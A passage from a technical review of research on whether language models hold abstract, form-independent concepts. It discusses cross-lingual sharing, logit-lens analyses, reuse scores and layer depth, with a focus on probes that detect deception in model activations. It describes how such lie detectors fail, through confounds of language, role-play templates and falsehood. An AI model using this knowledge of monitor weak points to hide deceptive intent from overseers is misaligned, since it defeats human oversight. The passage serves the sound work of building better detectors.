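X contains the activations for several wordings of a fact in one language, Y contains those for the same fact in the other language, and sim is the average cosine similarity. If the average is 0.8 within a language and 0.6 between languages, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

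That correlation is probably partly due to the number of facts that appeared in both languages, which differed between runs and affects both quantities. The score also isn't compared with a baseline of unrelated facts. If all activations in a model had a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the score would be close to 1 whether or not the model had unified anything.

Blum and colleagues identify two reasons why models keep languages apart. The first is that the language of a text can help to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. Adding new facts that evened out these frequencies improved transfer between languages, and adding facts that exaggerated the differences made it worse. The second is that the language may be easy to recognise. With a character-level tokenizer, transfer was better when both languages were in lower case than when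 one was in capitals.

Something similar seems to happen in larger models. Four open models answered factual questions more consistently in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. This may be why Greek, which has its own script, transfers worse to other European languages than expected from its history.

By the same logic, a model might represent a kind of deception separately in one language, such as romance scams in English, if nearly all its examples came from that language. This is speculation, since Blum and colleagues studied only simple facts, and names and cities had the same spelling in both invented languages. But the possibility is a reason to test a detector in each language where people will use it, especially languages with little training data or an unusual script.

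### Is the shared space neutral or English?

Even if the middle layers represent concepts in a shared space, that space could favour one language. A probe trained on English to detect concepts may then work best for ideas that English expresses easily.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to look for a favoured language in Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, so the right answer was "花".

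In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and became dominant in the last five layers. This pattern doesn't prove that the model translated "fleur" into "flower" and then into "花".

Wendler and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which the middle layers represent concepts that happen to lie closer to English words. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how flower-like the content is and one for language, and that the vector for "flower" is (1, −0.2) and the vector for "花" is (0.6, 1). The activation (10, 0) contains nothing about language, but the logit lens gives "flower" a score of 10 and "花" a score of 6, which makes the English word about 55 times as likely.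 If later layers change the activation to (10, 10), the scores become 8 and 16, and the Chinese word becomes more likely. The lens would show English first and then Chinese, even though the model never represented the English language.

The two explanations make different predictions about distinctions that English lacks. French uses *fleuve* for a river that reaches the sea and *rivière* for one that flows into another river. A model that replaced both with the English word "river" would lose the difference in its middle layers, while a model that used a space of concepts could preserve it. The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues can't distinguish between the two explanations, because five activations that all contained the English word "book" would also have a usable average.

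Another prediction is that the favoured language should depend on the training data. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested this with Llama 2, Llama 3, the mostly Chinese model Baichuan 2, and BLOOM, whose training data had a more balanced mix of languages. The hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the brain connects knowledge from the different senses. They compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations, using non-matching sentences as a baseline. Translations were more similar than the baseline in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers.

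The logit lens results differed between models. When the Llama models processed Chinese text, their middle layers were closest to English tokens. When Baichuan 2 processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens. For BLOOM, no language was clearly closest, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. A model can therefore share representations across languages without them being closest to any one language.

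Sharing across languages doesn't require English training data either. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by the entropy of its activity over languages, a measure similar to the entropy over forms. Average entropy rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as it did in models trained on 20% to 90% English. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a property of the architecture, but the pattern was absent in their 4-layer models. As with forms, high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because a feature for commas could also get a high score.

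Some papers still argue for a stronger role for English, including *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025). Part of the disagreement comes from the measurement methods. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first corrects each layer's activation so that it better predicts the final layer's. A third method didn't use the vocabulary and instead identified the language whose typical activations were closest.

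The logit lens gave English much more weight than the third method did, especially in models with a moderate range of languages, such as Llama 3.1. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, partly because it is trained to predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason. The third method is also biased, because its reference points come from texts in each input language. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of the model, and that without a known right answer they can't tell which is closest to the actual computation.

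On balance, the evidence favours a shared space that leans towards the dominant training language, to a degree that varies between models. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's multilingual features often had stronger direct effects on English outputs than on outputs in other languages, as if English were the default.

Middle layers can share concepts across languages and still carry information about which language the text is in. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports language-specific features throughout the network, rather than mainly in the first and last layers, as expected. A probe trained on English examples could therefore pick up some English-specific information, even in the middle of the network.

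### From words to pictures and sound

Changing the medium, for example from text to images, removes the words as well as the spelling, at least in principle. In the best-known example, from 2005, researchers recording from single brain cells in epilepsy patients described one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. Such cells were later called concept cells.

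In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported similar neurons in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. But the same model could classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on the apple. An image can contain text, so a neuron that responds to a picture may be responding to words in it. Speech is an even weaker test, because a recording of "the dog ate my homework" contains the same words as the written sentence.

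Wu and colleagues found the same tendency as for translations when they studied LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, and SALMONN, which also accepts audio. In the middle layers, activations for an image or a sound were often close to English words for its content. Using English words to change activations in the shared space also had predictable effects on the output for other types of input.

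Models that process both images and text are likely to share some concepts between the two because of how they are built. Developers usually take a finished language model and train an additional component to turn images into vectors that the language model can use. If a picture of a dog is then represented near the word "dog", this partly confirms that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence about whether a network would form a shared concept by itself.

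A bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that separately trained networks converge on the same abstract representation of the world as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. Harrasse and colleagues see the shared space of multilingual models as some support for it. Researchers often test the hypothesis by checking whether captions that are close together in a language model belong to pictures that are close together in a vision model. In the 2024 paper that proposed the hypothesis, agreement increased with the quality of the language model but reached only 0.16 on a scale up to 1.

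That is well above chance but far from a common representation. Some of the agreement may reflect broad topics, because pictures of dogs resemble each other and so do captions about dogs. As with similarities across surface forms, even perfect agreement about neighbours would not let a probe trained on one model work on the other unless researchers first learned a mapping between them. Wu and colleagues' claim is stronger in this respect, because they argue that one model uses a single space without such a mapping.

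Two silent comics could test whether a detector of deceptive intent trained on text also works on images. In one, a pupil tears up their homework, and in the other, a dog eats it. Both end with the same panel, in which the pupil points at the dog in front of the teacher. The detector should flag only the first comic. It couldn't use words or the final panel to tell the comics apart, but other honest comics would need to include torn paper so that it couldn't rely on that either.

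### Truth and deception probes in other languages

Lie detectors appear to transfer well between languages. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a linear probe on English lies that Qwen 2.5 1.5B told about capital cities. The probe then separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Its input was each activation's similarity to 48 neutral English prompts, rather than the activation itself.

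The score is perfect, but the lies came from a role-play instruction and the honest answers from direct questions. A role-play detector would also score 1.000, because a request to play a game of fiction means the same thing in Russian. Nyoma raises this problem for a related experiment, in which a probe trained on geography transferred perfectly to science and history.

Prompt length was another possible explanation, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts from an average of 42.8 tokens to 72.9, the same as the lies. The AUROC stayed at 1.000. However, padding can introduce a new difference between honest prompts and lies. In the length control that the paper describes in most detail, the filler was the word "Note:" repeated, which would mark a prompt as honest in any language.

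Changing how the model came to lie affected the probes more than changing the language. Probes trained on role-play and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family. This suggests that the probes detect more than one template's wording, but also that part of the perfect score depended on the template. A fairer test would add honest answers from the same role-play, for instance by telling the model to play a character who always gives the right capital.

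Even that would leave falsehood as an explanation, unless the set also included sincere mistakes about capitals in all five languages.

Researchers have also tested probes for truthfulness across languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) looks for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces without being told to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the English test sets into French, Bangla and Amharic, and people checked 100 examples per language from each set. About 4% had small errors, which the researchers corrected. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes the transfer from English to these three languages as strong. It adds that earlier studies had not tested sentences that switch between languages, as speakers of Hindi and English often do.

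Translated test sets contain the same questions as the originals, so researchers should hold out questions as well as languages. These probes seem to handle a change of language better than a change of task. The paper on code-mixing cites evidence that probes trained on one dataset transfer poorly to others that need different skills, even within English.

Translating a text may also change whether it counts as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested its probes only in English and notes that cultures differ in their norms around deception. If everyone in a business meeting understands "we will consider it" as a polite refusal, the speaker deceives nobody, but a literal translation could mislead listeners who take it as a promise. Native speakers should therefore relabel the translated texts instead of copying the labels from the English originals.

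## Testing reuse of a concept in new combinations

Someone who understands lying and chess can recognise a lie about a chess move without having encountered one before. Researchers can look for a similar ability in a network. On this view, a concept is abstract if the network's representation of it, usually a direction in activation space, still works when the concept appears in a new combination with other things.

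A combination can be new to the probe or new to the language model. If researchers leave role-play out of a probe's training data, role-play is new to the probe, but the model was probably trained on thousands of plays. If the probe still detects the concept in role-play, this shows that the model represents the concept in a reusable way, but not that the model could have handled the combination without having been trained on examples of it.

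### Four points and two scores

Suppose an activation had only three numbers. The table gives average activations for honest and deceptive texts, both as plain statements and in role-play, for two imaginary networks.

| Text | Scattered network | First + third number | Rectangular network | First + third number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest statement | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Deceptive statement | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
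| Honest role-play | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Deceptive role-play | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

In both networks, the third number is 1 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones. A probe trained on all four kinds of text could therefore score 100% on either network.

A probe trained only on the plain statements would add the first and third numbers and flag any total above 1 as deceptive. In the scattered network, both kinds of role-play total exactly 1, so noise determines the answer and accuracy is 50%. This happens because deception moves a plain statement by (1, 0, 1) but a role-play text by (−1, 0, 1), and the cosine between these directions is 0. In the rectangular network, deception moves both by (1, 0, 1), so the cosine is 1 and the probe classifies all the role-play correctly.

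Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, introduced two scores that capture this difference. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training, averaged over the possible ways of choosing them. The parallelism score compares directions:

parallelism score = highest, over all pairings, of the average cosine between the difference vectors

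Each difference vector is the average activation in a deceptive condition minus the average activation in the honest condition paired with it. In the scattered network, the score is 0 however the conditions are paired, and CCGP is 50%. In the rectangular network, the score is 1 and CCGP is 100%.

The two scores can lead to different conclusions. If role-play added (2, 1, 2) to both plain statements, the four points would form a slanted parallelogram. The parallelism score would still be 1, but the probe trained on statements would classify all role-play as deceptive because, as with cross-form probing, its threshold would not transfer along with its direction.

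### Recordings from monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues developed the scores for recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without warning. After the monkeys experienced the new rule for one image, they usually responded correctly to the others straight away. They seem to have inferred that the whole context had changed, instead of relearning the rule for each image.

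The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Shortly after an image appeared, a classifier could identify the context from activity in one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP there was at chance, so this area resembled the scattered network. Just before an image appeared, CCGP for context was above chance in all three areas.

The researchers also trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a classifier could read all of them from the last hidden layer, including arbitrary ones like 1, 4, 6 and 7 against the rest. But only the two splits the network had learned to report had a CCGP significantly above chance.

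The evidence linking the geometry to behaviour is less clear. When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points. That drop was not statistically significant, but the estimates were about three times as uncertain, so CCGP may not track mistakes any better than decoding accuracy does.

*The shape of our thoughts*, by the team behind a later human study, points out that the monkeys had also trained extensively before the recordings, so researchers could not see how the geometry develops. The human study, *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), used a similar task with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes the study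 in detail.

The 17 patients completed 36 usable sessions, and the researchers compared sessions in which patients made the inference with sessions in which they did not. For pairs of images, a classifier could decode the context from hippocampal activity about equally well in both kinds of session (67% and 63%), but CCGP and the parallelism score were significantly higher in sessions with inference. Five patients began to make the inference only after the researchers explained the rule, and learning by instruction produced a geometry similar to that produced by trial and error. Because each patient contributed few neurons, the analysis pooled neurons across patients and sessions, so the geometry was not measured in any single brain.

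### The reversal-learning task in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) turned this task into text. Each line contained one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", a response ("left" or "right") and a reward of $25 or $5. The model received all the earlier lines plus a new word and had to choose the response. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct response switched for all four words. If the correct response to "baf" changed from "left" to "right", a model that inferred the switch could also reverse its answer for "teq".

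Zeng and Wang tested 11 open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the second new word after each switch, which requires at least 10 correct answers across 12 switches. About 16% of sessions met this standard. In these, accuracy rose from near zero on the first word after a switch to about 80% on the second, though selecting sessions this way guarantees a large rise. People made the inference more often than the models.

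The two contexts, two responses and two rewards give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, which again allow 35 balanced splits. For each split, Zeng and Wang computed CCGP by leaving out one of the four conditions on each side, which can be done in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. For the parallelism score, they matched the four conditions on one side with the four on the other in all 24 ways and kept the highest score.

The table shows the scores for context, first without inference and then with it. The first two rows use all 16 ways of leaving out conditions. The last two rows come from a separate analysis that trained a classifier on some words in both contexts and tested it on other words.

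| Activations | Decoding accuracy | CCGP | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new word | 0.895 → 0.921 | 0.884 → 0.911 | 0.598 → 0.702 |
| After the new word | 0.728 → 0.861 | 0.576 → 0.666 | 0.468 → 0.549 |
| After the new word, tested on other words | 0.788 → 0.862 | 0.754 → 0.850 | 0.407 → 0.495 |
| The same, highest third of layers | 0.843 → 0.922 | 0.814 → 0.916 | 0.451 → 0.534 |

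Even when the models did not make the inference, they represented the context in a fairly reusable way before the new word appeared. When they did make it, all three scores were higher, and the increase after the new word was greatest in the top third of layers. In both cases, the word's identity was almost perfectly readable from the lower layers onwards.

The CCGP scores in the first two rows are hard to interpret because a model that lacks the variable can score well below 50%. Suppose the activations encoded the four words but not the context. In 12 of the 16 splits, the two conditions left out of training involve different words, such as "baf" in context 1 and "teq" in context 2. The classifier was then trained on "baf" only in context 2 and "teq" only in context 1, so it gets both wrong. In the other four splits, the same word is left out in both contexts, and the classifier performs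 at chance. CCGP would be (12 × 0 + 4 × 0.5)/16 = 12.5%. This probably explains why CCGP in the lower layers of some models was only 0.29, and why the scores are higher when the classifier is tested on other words.

Another weakness of the comparison between sessions is that model size could explain some of the difference. Larger models made the inference more often, and their activations also tended to show a clearer context geometry. A comparison within the sessions that showed inference is more convincing. In those sessions, the context geometry was weaker on trials the model got wrong, especially as measured by the parallelism score.

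### Training the behaviour and training the geometry

Zeng and Wang also changed the models to see whether behaviour and geometry would change together. They first fine-tuned the models on other sessions of the same task, with different made-up words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. The parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and CCGP rose from 0.591 to 0.666, even though the training objective included no measure of geometry. But fine-tuning changes many things at once, so this experiment can't show that the geometry caused the improvement.

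In the reverse experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models to make the difference vectors for context, response and reward more parallel, but gave them no practice in predicting responses. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, about 2.7 times the original figure. Applying this training only to the lowest third of layers raised accuracy on the second new word by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Applying it to the middle third raised it by 17 points, and applying it to the highest third raised it by 21.

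The training directly rewards parallel directions, so the important result is the gain in behaviour. But this gain may not be due to geometry alone, because the training used the correct response on every trial to sort the activations into conditions. Each word that means "left" in one context means "right" in the other. If a model encoded only the words, its average direction from "left" to "right" would point opposite ways in the two contexts. To make these directions parallel, the model has to encode the correct response, so the training indirectly teaches it the answers. Training another copy to encode the correct response, without requiring parallel directions, would help to separate the effect of geometry from the effect of learning the answers.

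### Reuse by the model itself

An earlier method tests reuse by measuring what a model learns, without examining its activations. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained models on two tasks, A and B, which both involved translating sentences with an English-like grammar into a formal notation. The tasks had the same grammar but different words. Task B's training examples contained only simple sentences, while its test included much more deeply nested ones. If a model had learned the grammar from task A, and not just particular word combinations, training on A should help it with B.

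The language model T5 got 18.7% of the test sentences right after training on B alone and 71.9% after training on A first. GPT-2 improved from 8.0% to 47.9%. For comparison, An and colleagues designed a task C that uses the same words as A but reverses the word order in the output rules. After training on C before B, T5 got 16.0% right and GPT-2 got 8.1%, so extra practice with long sentences was not enough to produce the gain.

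Unlike a CCGP test, this method uses combinations that are new to the model. However, it requires further training, so it measures what a model can learn to reuse rather than what its current activations represent. That makes it poorly suited to a lie detector, which has to work on the model as it is.

### Building a representation by addition

In the rectangular network, each activation is the sum of one vector for the setting and one for honesty. Role-play contributes (0, 1, 0) and deception contributes (1, 0, 1), so deceptive role-play has the activation (1, 1, 1). This property, called additive composition, is a stricter requirement than a high parallelism score because deception has to move the activation by the same distance in every setting, as well as in the same direction.

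Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, measures how closely real representations follow such a rule. The researcher specifies the parts of each input, a rule for combining them and a measure of distance. An optimiser then finds the vectors for the parts that best reproduce the activations. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error:

error = average distance between f(x) and the combination of the vectors for the parts of x

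The error is 0 for the rectangular network. For the scattered network, the best sums are (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1) for plain statements and (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 1, 1) for role-play. Each sum is 0.5 away from the real activation, so the error is 0.5.

To judge whether an error is large, *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides it by the error for randomly assigned attributes. Shuffling the four labels in the scattered network would again give an error of 0.5, so the ratio is 1, which means the true labels fit no better than arbitrary ones. In the rectangular network, the ratio is 0.

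Andreas applied the measure to vectors for two-word phrases, with addition as the rule for combining the words. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. This makes sense because a nest egg is neither a nest nor an egg. But the correlation between the errors and people's ratings of how well the words explain the phrase was only −0.34.

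Addition may be too simple a rule for a language model. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes the model's representations of two parts of a phrase and searches for the function that best combines them. Andreas warns that researchers must limit the choice of functions in advance. If every input has a different combination of parts, an unrestricted function can memorise the answers and reach an error of 0.

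A low error doesn't guarantee useful representations either. In another experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks in which a speaker described two objects to a listener in an invented code. A third of the possible combinations never appeared in training. Pairs whose codes had lower errors showed a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new combinations, but they also tended to earn lower rewards overall. Some speakers sent the same message whatever the objects were, which is easy to reproduce as a sum but gives the listener no information. A low error also wasn't necessary. Two pairs whose codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new combinations, 0.61 and 0.59.

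### Who deceives whom

Addition also discards each concept's role. "The assistant deceives the user" and "The user deceives the assistant" have the same sum, because both combine "deceive", "user" and "assistant". Yet a developer would want a detector to flag a chatbot that deceives its user, and probably not one that correctly reports that a user deceived it. Keeping track of which thing has which role is called binding. Andreas describes the same problem with shapes, where a sum cannot distinguish a green square and a blue triangle from a green triangle and a blue square.

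One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding. For messages about two objects, Andreas used the rule

combination = Aθ + Bθ′

where θ and θ′ are the vectors for the parts, and A and B are matrices for the two positions. Let "user" be (1, 0) and "assistant" be (0, 1). Suppose A puts the deceiver's vector in the first two of four places, and B puts the victim's in the last two. Leaving out the vector for "deceive", which is the same in both sentences, gives:

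| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum with roles |
|---|---|---|
| The user deceives the assistant | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The assistant deceives the user | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

A probe can now detect that the assistant is the deceiver by reading the second number.

This solution can fail a careless test of reuse. Changing the deceiver from the user to the assistant moves the activation by (−1, 1, 0, 0), while making the same change to the victim moves it by (0, 0, −1, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0, so the concept "assistant" fails the parallelism test across roles, even though the network separates the roles perfectly. The variable to test is "the assistant is the deceiver", which should have the same direction whether the victim is a user, a doctor or another program.

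Language models can usually tell who deceived whom in a short story, so they must represent roles somehow. Xu and colleagues also found that word order affected Llama 3 70B's ability to name an object from its description, whereas a plain sum of the words would ignore order. But a single activation, or an average over a whole text, may not contain the roles in a form that a linear probe can read. The model could store them on the tokens for each character and combine them only when answering.

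A related problem arises when a brain tracks several moving characters. It has to keep their positions distinct, but some of the structure of its code should be reusable across characters, because they can all occupy the same places. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded hippocampal neurons while people played a game with prey and a predator. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of the player's, prey's and predator's positions.

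To test binding in a language model, researchers can swap who deceives whom while keeping the same words. They should also vary the sentence structure, for example by including both "The assistant lies to the user" and "The user falls for the assistant's lie". Otherwise, a probe could learn that the first character mentioned is always the deceiver. Training the probe on some victims and testing it on others would show whether the model's representation of the deceiver is reusable.

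### What reuse tests miss

Correlates of deception, such as falsehood or words like "lie", can also be reusable. Unless deception varies independently of these correlates across the texts, a direction for one of them could get perfect CCGP and parallelism scores.

A low score doesn't prove the concept is missing. A model could have one direction for deception in plain statements and another for deception in role-play, and use both reliably. A probe trained on one setting would fail on the other, although a probe trained on both might work well. The scores also rely on the assumption that the model encodes the concept linearly, and averaging activations can hide differences within a condition. If "role-play" includes both stage plays and chatbots with personas, a probe that works on the combined category could still fail on one of the two.

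The result also depends on which conditions the researchers leave out of training. Suppose they train a probe on deliberate lies that are false and honest statements that are true. A probe that learned to detect falsehood would score 100% on the same kinds of statements about other topics. It would score 50% on equal numbers of false lies and sincere mistakes, and 0% on sincere mistakes and attempts to deceive that happen to be true, such as a pupil's claim that the dog ate her homework when she doesn't know that it did. A probe that learned to detect deceptive intent would score 100% on all three tests.

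## Reading abstraction from layer depth or a feature hierarchy

Tests of wording, language and new combinations all need specially written texts, so researchers sometimes infer how abstract a representation is from its position instead. They look at the layer where a concept becomes readable, or at a feature's place in a tree that runs from broad categories like *animal* to narrow ones like *poodle*. Either position can be useful to know, but neither shows that a representation is independent of surface form.

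### A probe at every layer

To find where a concept becomes readable, researchers train a separate probe on each layer's activations. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) writes the probe for layer ℓ as

p_ℓ(y | x) = softmax(W_ℓ h_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ(x) is the activation on the last token of text x, W_ℓ and b_ℓ are the weights and offsets that the probe learns, and softmax turns the scores into a probability for each label y.

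Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, condensed such results into one number per task. Their probes were cumulative, meaning that the probe for layer ℓ could read all the layers up to ℓ. If Δℓ is the accuracy gained by adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δℓ / Σ Δℓ

The sum starts at layer 1, so it excludes whatever a probe can predict from the word vectors alone. If accuracy rises by 10 points at layer 4, 20 points at layer 12 and 5 points at layer 20, the expected layer is (40 + 240 + 100)/35, or about 10.9.

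The expected layer is only an average. In this example, accuracy does not change at layer 10 or 11, and equal gains at layers 2 and 20 would give almost the same result. If accuracy fell by 5 points at layer 20 instead of rising, the expected layer would drop to (40 + 240 − 100)/25 = 7.2, so a change late in the network would make the concept look shallower. Cumulative probes make such drops rare because they still have access to the earlier layers.

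In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Older language software analyzed these in much the same order. The result encouraged people to picture a network as a pipeline in which each layer is more abstract than the one before.

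The paper also contains evidence against a strict pipeline. For many tasks, the largest gains came in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to shallow shortcuts that work on easy examples. Individual sentences could depart from the pipeline's order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after they had identified it as the thing that was "smoked".

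Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed that the order of tasks by expected layer also depends on the test examples. They measured context length, the number of tokens that a prediction has to span, and found that several tasks had a higher expected layer when the spans were longer. They could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths. Grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names when both were in the same length range, whichever range that was, but a higher one when the dependencies spanned at least nine tokens and the names only three to five.

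The same could happen with deception. Suppose deception becomes readable at layer 3 in short texts and layer 8 in long ones, while role-play does so at layers 4 and 9, respectively. Deception is readable earlier at both lengths. But if 80% of the deceptive texts are long and 80% of the role-play texts are short, the average layer is 7 for deception and 5 for role-play. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend reporting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths, or giving both tasks the same mix of lengths.

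### Why the middle layers often generalise best

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that depend on meaning, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage was 2 to 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. This is evidence against the idea that abstraction simply increases with depth, because the last layer should then be the most useful for these tasks.

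A likely reason is that the last layers of a language model prepare its prediction of the next token. Skean and colleagues found some support for this in vision models. In four models that do not predict an image piece by piece, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. In a fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next word, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. However, left-to-right prediction can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's middle layers also beat its last one, and BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

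*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) offers a more general account, which assumes that data have a hidden hierarchy with meaning at the top and the details of each language at the bottom. According to the theory, this hierarchy is enough to explain why representations of different languages are most similar in the middle layers. But the peak is only roughly in the middle. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes multilingual models in which similarity between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then fell.

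Other researchers look for an abstract stage by measuring the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set of points. A bead on a curved wire has three coordinates in the room, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it on the wire, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1.

Researchers can estimate the dimension from distances. On a line, reaching twice as many neighbours means going twice as far. On a surface, it means going only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as far, and in d dimensions, 2^(1/d) times as far. This gives

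d ≈ ln 2 / ln(distance to neighbour 2k / distance to neighbour k)

If the 20th-nearest activation is typically 1.035 times as far away as the 10th-nearest, the intrinsic dimension is about 20.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations at every layer of five models, using the last token of 20-token passages. Each activation had 4,096 numbers, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It peaked between about layers 7 and 20 of 32 in four models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT. The dimension stayed low when the words were shuffled, so the peak seems to depend on meaningful text.

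During the peak, probes got worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words in it, while probes for grammar and plausibility came close to their best accuracy. After the peak, information about specific words tended to increase again. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happens because the model is preparing to output a word. Models whose peak began earlier predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error.

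Later work broadly confirms the peak. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a maximum of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six models, or 1 to 3% of the size of the activations. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) also found a peak in the middle layers, but some models had a second one near the end.

However, high dimension is not a reliable sign of abstraction. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same rules in two vocabularies with no words in common. In the middle layers, activations for the two vocabularies became more similar as the intrinsic dimension fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, because it may take many dimensions to tell apart passages on thousands of subjects but only a few to tell apart a few rules. Intrinsic dimension describes the whole collection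 of activations, so it depends on the choice of texts as well as the model, and it can't show whether the model represents any particular concept.

### Why depth is weak evidence

Depth carries some information about abstraction. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the representations of different models. In the first layer, scrambled sentences produced nearly as much agreement between models as intact ones. In deeper layers, agreement on scrambled sentences fell, while agreement on paraphrases moved closer to the level for intact sentences. But these results are averages over many texts, and there are several reasons not to apply them to a single concept.

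A concept's probe score can fall before it rises in later layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tracked four concepts through Gemma 2 2B. The probe scores for reasoning were lower between layers 6 and 14 than at layer 0, and recovered only at layer 15. A researcher who stopped at layer 14 might have concluded that the model did not represent reasoning. Probes read truthfulness best near the middle of the model and toxicity best in later layers. If depth measured abstraction, toxicity would be more abstract than truthfulness, which is hard to believe because a single insult can reveal toxicity.

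Probes can also detect abstract concepts at layer 0 if those concepts have a typical vocabulary. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for ambition in Llama 3 8B reached 87% accuracy at layer 0, where each vector depends only on its own token. The probe averaged over all the tokens, so words like "career" and "goal" could have been enough. With only the final token, accuracy at layer 0 was close to 50% for all four concepts in the study. The layer at which a probe can detect ambition therefore depends on which activations the researcher reads. *Where meaning lives* (2026) raises the same concern about studies that use only one method to extract activations.

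A single layer can hold both abstract and form-specific information. Middle layers still encode which language a text is in, and Opiełka and colleagues found invariant heads and answer-driving heads in similar layers. Information can also persist through much of the network because every layer adds to the same residual stream. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the same kind of probe could read numbers accurately from all the intermediate layers of six models, including layers it had not been trained on. It makes little sense to assign such a representation to a single layer.

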